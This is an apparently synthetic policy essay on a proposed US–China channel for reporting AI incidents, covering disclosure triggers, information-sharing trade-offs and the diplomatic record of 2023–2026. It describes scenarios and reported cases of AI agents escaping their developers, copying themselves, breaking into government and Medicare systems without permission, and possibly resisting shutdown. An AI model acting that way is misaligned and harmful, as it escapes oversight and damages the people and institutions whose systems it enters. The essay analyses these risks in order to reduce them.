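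The most developed public proposal for filling these gaps is Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. It proposes a standing dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren think such dialogues last when the two sides meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and see some practical or strategic value in taking part.

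The hardest detail to settle may be which incidents should trigger disclosure. Before the September agreement, the United States had proposed sharing information about incidents at the level of national security, according to Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would fall below that threshold but would meet Paul Triolo's looser test of unauthorized access.

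A trigger based on harm is easier to defend to a rival, but it takes effect too late for a system that is still spreading. The European Union's AI Act has the same weakness. Its definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. This threshold is hard to assess uniformly even under a single body of law, as *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out, and it would be harder still for two rival governments.

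They could borrow the two-out-of-four test in the International Health Regulations. For AI the questions might be:

1. Is the developer unable to confirm that it has stopped every copy?
2. Has the system entered computers in the other country without permission?
3. Could the other government mistake this for a deliberate attack?
4. Has it seriously harmed people or essential services, or could it soon?

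An agent that broke into a Chinese ministry's statistics portal would meet the second condition and probably the third, even if its developer had already switched it off. An agent that misbehaved only inside its developer's own network would normally meet none, and the two governments could wait to discuss it at a routine meeting. Governments would send more notices under these conditions than if they reported only serious harm. That may be an advantage, because officials would get practice using the channel before a catastrophe.

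The government of the country where the developer is based would normally send the notification. EconoTimes paraphrases US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving "its" models. This works for a model that one company keeps to itself, but it works badly for open-weight models, because an American could alter a Chinese model and run it on a server in Brazil without the original developer knowing. For these models, the duty to notify would have to fall on whichever government found out first. A government that suspects an incident should also be able to ask the other about it, and the other should have to answer within a fixed time, as states must when the WHO asks.

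The developer's report has to reach an official authorized to pass it on, and that official needs a counterpart who will read it. Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. These staff could handle routine cases. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that if an incident affected nuclear command or similarly critical systems, communication should quickly reach the two leaders.

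The first message should be short, because in the first hour the receiver mainly needs to know that no attack is under way. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other of this. An assurance alone is weak, since an attacker would say the same. It is more believable if it comes with the means to stop the software, because few attackers would hand those over during an attack. Technical details that help contain a shared hazard can therefore also reassure a rival.

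In the imagined case of a model that escapes from state A to a data centre in state B, A's officials would have to weigh B's need for each detail against what B would learn from it.

| Information | Why B needs it | What it reveals about A |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses and traffic patterns | To find the copy | Little |
| Accounts and payment methods the copy is using | To cut off its access to more machines | Little |
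| Whether it makes more copies, and how | To know when the search is over | How well the model can spread |
| Software flaws it exploits | To close them | What the model can find, and a means of attack until owners fix the flaws |
| The computing hardware it needs | To rule out machines too small to run it | Roughly how large or efficient the model is |
| Training data and methods | No use in the search | How to build a similar model |

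A should send the addresses and accounts at once and withhold the training methods. Software flaws are harder to decide, because A's intelligence agencies may want to keep a flaw for their own use, and B's may want to exploit it elsewhere before anyone fixes it. The least bad solution is probably to tell B and the software's maker at the same time, so that neither government has the flaw to itself for long.

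Companies have some experience of sharing such information with competitors. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response*. However, the forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and its members are not military rivals, as some states are.

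After receiving a notice from A, B should be free to isolate the copy, shut it down, warn the owners of affected machines and ask for more details. In return, B could promise not to use the notice as grounds for sanctions or publish it without A's consent. Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how well it protects sensitive information, and a single leak might make both governments stop sending anything useful.

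B could also promise to delete the copy, but A would have no way to check, because B could secretly make another first. A would have to assume that a notice might help B's intelligence service obtain the model. This gives A a strong reason to stay silent, especially when the model is more capable and therefore more dangerous. Having technicians from both countries witness the shutdown would help to show that the copy had stopped running, but not that nobody had kept the file. It is better to secure the weights so well that a model cannot take them with it. Bucknall and colleagues include standards for doing so among the protocols they think rivals could develop together.

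Once the incident is over, officials could go through it together, as Godek and Elmgren propose. American and Chinese officers already do something similar. At maritime safety talks in Hawaii in November 2025, they discussed typical encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to 24 Chasa's *САЩ и Китай проведоха преговори за морска сигурност в Хавай* (2025). A naval officer can describe how close two ships came without explaining how the engines work. AI specialists would have to find a similar level of detail that let them discuss what the agent did and which safeguards failed without revealing how it was built.

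A confidential notice to B does not reach the third countries where other copies may be running. A could send them a shorter version with only the addresses, the traffic patterns and a telephone number. Data-centre owners would then know what to look for, and the notice would reveal very little to anyone else. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said publicly whether their channel would allow this.

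## What US–China talks have done with the subject, and where it might go next

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Their presidents had first discussed the dangers of AI almost three years earlier, and trade negotiators had since taken over the subject from diplomats.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023 in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times calls this the first high-level US–China discussion of the dangers of AI. It reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency hotline for AI. The presidents agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI and left the details to officials.

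Those officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans soon lost their initial high hopes. The Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as a largely theoretical worry and quickly turned to American export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back.

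In its summary of the meeting, Beijing stressed its objections to American restrictions. The White House complained in its summary about the misuse of AI, including by China. Each government therefore told the public mainly about the other's bad behaviour, although the meeting was supposed to be about a danger they shared.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times two explanations for the Chinese attitude. One was that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match human intelligence across the board, so misalignment and loss of control seemed abstract to them and hardly relevant to how China was using AI. The other was that they regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. An example of the danger may change the minds of officials who find it abstract, but those who suspect a trap will also suspect the example,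 at least if an American shows it to them.

The Geneva talks produced no agreement, and no second round followed before Biden left office. But on 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly. Sullivan described the nuclear statement to the Los Angeles Times as "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

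The newspaper summarizes the accord as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than what the presidents affirmed. Command and control includes the sensors that detect a launch, the software that interprets their signals and the networks that carry orders. A state could use AI in all of these and still leave the final decision to a president, who might have only a few minutes to decide based on the software's output.

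China and the United States could probably agree on this narrow promise first because it required little of either side. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022, and no government was openly planning to let a machine decide whether to wage nuclear war. Neither side had to slow down a company or admit an inspector. Diplomats were also used to working on the prevention of accidental nuclear war. The promise did not address the risk of a model escaping from its developer.

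### The return of the red telephone

Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the AI dialogue with China. He found the new administration far more laissez-faire than Biden's and not particularly interested in the dialogue.

The White House's attitude changed in spring 2026, after the American company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos. According to the Los Angeles Times, people in industry and government saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to get into government databases, banks and hospitals. Officials told the newspaper that, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. A senior American official said the White House wanted to use the leaders' meeting to open the conversation, but had yet to decide how formal the channel should be.

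This alarm was mostly about misuse, so officials could share it without believing in misalignment. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents that summer were much closer to loss of control.

In May, Aalok Mehta, who directs the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that formal talks with China still had almost no support among American policymakers, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubted China's claim to be uninterested in human-level AI. He thought China was behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice.

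Trump and Xi agreed to create the channel only in September. On the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who were already in charge of trade talks between the two countries, held the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the dialogue took place during the eighth round of the economic and trade consultation mechanism. That round also dealt with tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, terms diplomats usually use when they do not want to disclose what was discussed.

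### Two accounts of the September agreement

The White House published the results of the summit late on 25 September. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was similar but used different terms.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
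| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For incidents related to AI |

The Chinese column's wording for the channel comes from a caption in the Chinese news outlet Caixin. According to EconoTimes, the White House said the two leaders chose the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence" for the technologies the arrangement covers.

The name could affect which events count as incidents. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Nothing that happened in 2026 would be an "SI incident" in that sense, while a faulty chatbot might qualify under the Chinese wording. Both sides presumably mean something in between, but neither has published a definition.

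Neither government named loss of control in the accounts journalists reported. The phrase "risks and benefits" covers anything from cyberattacks to unemployment. The mention of benefits probably made the agreement easier for both leaders. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), both had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow development. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

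Bessent was more specific on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. Besides the direct channel for serious incidents, he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgement, according to The Straits Times. He also warned that their interests would not always coincide.

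Testing before release is the most useful item on this list for preventing loss of control, because a developer that finds a problem can still withhold the model. But EconoTimes points out that China's public summary did not list these areas of work, so perhaps only the American side wanted them.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is the closest either leader's published remarks on the talks have come to naming loss of control.

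Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. Bessent then told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

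Bessent described the military agreement in two different ways in that interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that SI makes, and also that no "major" operation should start without a human. A warship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but not the second. "Involved" could also mean anything from an officer studying the evidence for an hour to one pressing a button when a computer prompts him.

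According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contained the agreement, so the two governments have no shared text to consult if they later disagree about it. Even a well-drafted version would address officers trusting machines too much, which is a different problem from a developer losing control of a model. "Human control" can describe the solution to either problem, so Xi's remark and Bessent's may sound more alike than they are.

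The two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China–US relationship of strategic stability". Xi again used the phrase to describe the relationship as a whole. In Xinhua's account, he then turned to trade, drugs, illegal immigration, telephone fraud, AI and Taiwan.

The leaders discussed nuclear weapons separately. According to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), Bessent reported a "very robust discussion" of how to contain the weapons' growth, and Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

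The AI dialogue was due to meet again in November, but EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had not announced a date. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as the 27th and reported that preparations were going ahead under the trade mechanism, but it named no source. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin still described the meeting as planned, which suggests that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen did not count as the promised round. It is unclear whether the round took place.

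### Why the talks resumed

The simplest explanation is that events frightened both governments into talking. The timing fits, since Chinese delegates could call runaway AI theoretical in 2024 but two years later could read about agents breaking into a government website. American officials also cited Mythos as the reason for reviving the idea of a channel.

But Chinese officials had become more explicit about loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, before either event. Something other than the Mythos alarm must have persuaded its drafters, though Mythos may have made the subject more urgent for their superiors. The two governments had been exploring a channel since spring, so the order of events does not prove that the summer's incidents caused their September agreement.

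A change of leaders explains less. Xi led China throughout. Trump's return to office in January 2025 helps to explain why the American side dropped the subject, but he took it up again sixteen months later. His return does more to explain why Bessent did the talking. Bessent leads on relations with China in this administration, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so a new subject would naturally have gone to him.

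Both leaders also had economic reasons to get along. Their trade truce was due to expire in January 2027, and an AI dialogue let them announce progress without conceding anything on tariffs or chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Beijing's friendliness in Shenzhen as a way of stopping the spread of American chip controls. The same newspaper's *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* says an important party congress in 2027 gives Xi another reason to keep relations calm.

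Trade interests explain the friendly tone and the timing well, but the content less well. If the two governments had only needed something pleasant to announce, they could have chosen cancer research. Instead they chose a channel for reporting accidents, which obliges them to think about accidents and may embarrass them later. Most plausibly, they put the subject on the agenda because they were alarmed, and the trade truce gave them meetings at which to discuss it.

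Some Americans suspect that China has another motive for talking. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese experts had been impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some leaders of Chinese laboratories thought they might never catch up. A state in that position might welcome talks that slow the leader down. The newspaper also cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its talks with the Obama administration about hacking, where Washington came to believe it had given too much away. But China was behind in 2024 too, and its delegates then resisted discussing limits. Being behind also makes a state afraid of rules that would keep it there.

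A serious trade dispute would show whether alarm or trade is the stronger motive for the dialogue. Alarm would be the better explanation if the dialogue continued while the two countries were raising tariffs on each other, and trade would be if it stopped. A milder test came in November 2026, when Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China threatened countermeasures, but the leaders met anyway and promised more cooperation on AI.

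### A dialogue run by trade officials

One would not expect a finance minister and a vice premier for trade to handle a runaway AI model in either of the two traditions. Stability talks usually involve generals, diplomats and weapons experts. Health ministries report epidemics, and nuclear regulators report reactor accidents. The AI dialogue has been added to a tariff negotiation mainly, it seems, because that negotiation was already working.

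Discussing AI through the trade channel has advantages. The trade teams had met eight times by September, and Bessent and He can get a decision from their presidents quickly. Economic officials are also used to dealing with private companies, which own the models. The arms control consultations, which China suspended in 2024, have been less dependable.

The disadvantage is that trade negotiators' job is to exchange concessions, while a warning about an escaped model ought to go out at once, with nothing asked in return. If the same officials are arguing about soybeans that week, they may be tempted to delay the warning or use it as leverage. The other side may also wonder whether a warning is meant to influence the negotiation.

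The conflict is sharpest over chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited by The Straits Times, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. So the Treasury, which asks Beijing to report accidents, also helps decide how much computing power Chinese developers can get.

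Bessent sees no contradiction between these two jobs. He told CNBC that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. A Chinese official who read both remarks could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted cooperation on accidents and superiority in everything else.

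The Americans were frustrated when the Chinese brought up export controls in Geneva. They can hardly object in a trade forum, where export controls belong on the agenda. Discussing them there may even make an agreement possible, since a state that is behind usually wants something in return for restraint. But chips are an awkward thing to offer, because Washington restricts them to keep China from training larger models.

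### What the two governments could discuss next

Liu Chong of CICIR, a Chinese think tank that advises the government on foreign affairs, would begin with shared terms for the risks. The Shenzhen meeting shows why they are needed. The two sides have published or described commitments to "human control", "human judgement" and human "involvement" without explaining what any of them requires. The Chinese term for loss of control can also cover terrorists learning how to build weapons. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, similarly argues that without shared criteria for a warning and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

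MacCarthy and Schonander, who write from the American side, propose a modest technical exchange. Kyle Chan of Brookings also thinks cooperation could start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. Specialists might, for example, compare ways of testing whether a model resists being shut down. They could begin soon, and each country could apply the lessons at home without waiting for the other. However, an exchange would not stop developers from skipping a test they may already know how to run because a competitor is about to release a model.

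The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the talks should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. This goes further than comparing methods, because a requirement implies a law or at least an order. It also fits Bessent's suggestion about testing, so the two governments might easily agree to discuss it. Carrying it out would be harder, because Trump opposes strong regulation and China's binding rules on AI have dealt mainly with political content. A rule about release would also miss accidents that happen before release, such as the Medicare breach, which involved an internal model.

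The most ambitious proposal comes from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. It recommends steps towards pacing AI development, so that the most capable systems arrive no faster than people can learn to control them.

| Proposal | What the governments would have to do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms (Liu Chong) | Agree on definitions | Both understand the danger and race anyway |
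| Technical exchange (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Let specialists compare methods | Developers ignore the methods |
| Duties before release (Abiri) | Make their own developers follow rules | A model escapes before release |
| Pacing (Center for American Progress) | Hold back progress together | One of them cheats |

The first two proposals are the easiest, but they leave the race as it is. If each state gains by racing no matter what its rival does, better definitions and tests may reduce the number of accidents but will not persuade either state to wait. Pacing would deal with the race directly, but it is the proposal both leaders have most clearly turned down, and the two governments have no agreed way to check whether the other is keeping to it.

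Pacing also raises an argument about who should slow down. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that American companies concentrate on human-level AI while China concentrates on spreading AI through its factories and wider economy. If that is right, Beijing can say that the danger comes from American laboratories and that they should slow down first. Many Americans doubt that account of China's priorities. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described their suspicion that the Chinese emphasis on applications might be meant to hide a secret programme. Any agreement on pacing would have to work even when a government believes its rival is lying about its aims.

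Easy steps may prepare the way for hard ones. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and they had some practice in talking to each other by the time they signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons in 1972. But missiles changed slowly enough for diplomats to keep up over those nine years, a longer period than large language models have been in wide public use. A government that thinks the danger is close should therefore begin work on verification now, while others are still arguing about definitions.

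### Leaders or specialists

The case for keeping AI in high-level talks between the two governments is strong. Only people close to the presidents can order a developer to stop, or can relax a chip control in return for something. Almost everything the two countries have agreed on AI came out of a presidential summit or the preparations for one. The Geneva meeting was the only one that officials held separately from a summit, and it produced nothing.

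The objection to relying on leaders is that they agree on vague phrases. In Shenzhen they left "minimum" undefined and did not write down the promise about military decisions. Their talks also depend on how well they are getting on. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump has only two years left in office. An incident channel has to work under his successor too, and at any time, whether or not a summit is planned.

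A separate technical venue would answer these objections better. Its members would understand the models, meet on a fixed schedule and stay in contact even during trade disputes. They could settle details that leaders leave out, such as what counts as an incident. The US and Soviet naval officers who reviewed incidents at sea kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, partly because their work was useful and narrow in scope.

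But specialists who discover that a model is unsafe may be unable to stop anyone from using it. They may also have little to say to each other if their governments distrust the exercise. The Chinese delegates in Geneva spoke about export controls because Beijing cared about them, and sending more engineers would probably not have changed the delegates' instructions. Governments may also point to a busy technical group as proof that they are dealing with the danger, while their most important decisions make it worse.

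These objections are reasons to have both a written mandate from the leaders and a technical group that meets whether or not the leaders do. The group could remain formally under the trade mechanism at first, as long as its warnings do not have to pass through tariff negotiators.

### Separating military from civilian risks

Another proposal is to divide the subject between two groups. Military officers and diplomats would discuss human control of weapons, AI in warning systems and the danger that one side mistakes an AI accident for an attack. Civilian regulators and technical specialists would discuss testing, escaped models and incident reports.

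The two groups need different people and different amounts of secrecy. An officer who explains how his country uses AI in its missile warning system may reveal a weakness, so he will want few people present and a confidential record. A regulator who explains how to recognize an escaped model wants data-centre owners around the world to know. If the same committee handles both, it will probably apply military secrecy to both, and the warnings will reach fewer people. Separate tracks would also limit the damage from a quarrel. China could suspend a military dialogue over Taiwan, as it did with arms control talks in 2024, while civilian officials continued to exchange warnings.

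The same models serve civilian and military users, so the nuclear-accident convention's exemption for warheads is hard to copy for AI. If a model escapes, nobody may know at first whether it will spread to a bank's systems or a military radar network.

A single contact point in each country would solve part of this problem. It would pass every urgent warning to both groups, and they could decide later which of them should investigate. The groups would then divide the slower work, such as drafting rules and reviewing past incidents, where a few weeks of argument over responsibility would do less harm. The officers could take on what Bessent calls an agreement on military decisions. They would have to put it in writing and decide whether it covers "any" decision or only "major" ones.

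Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida. Their officials have to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole, and they could use it to name the two offices that will answer the telephone without committing either country to slow down AI development.
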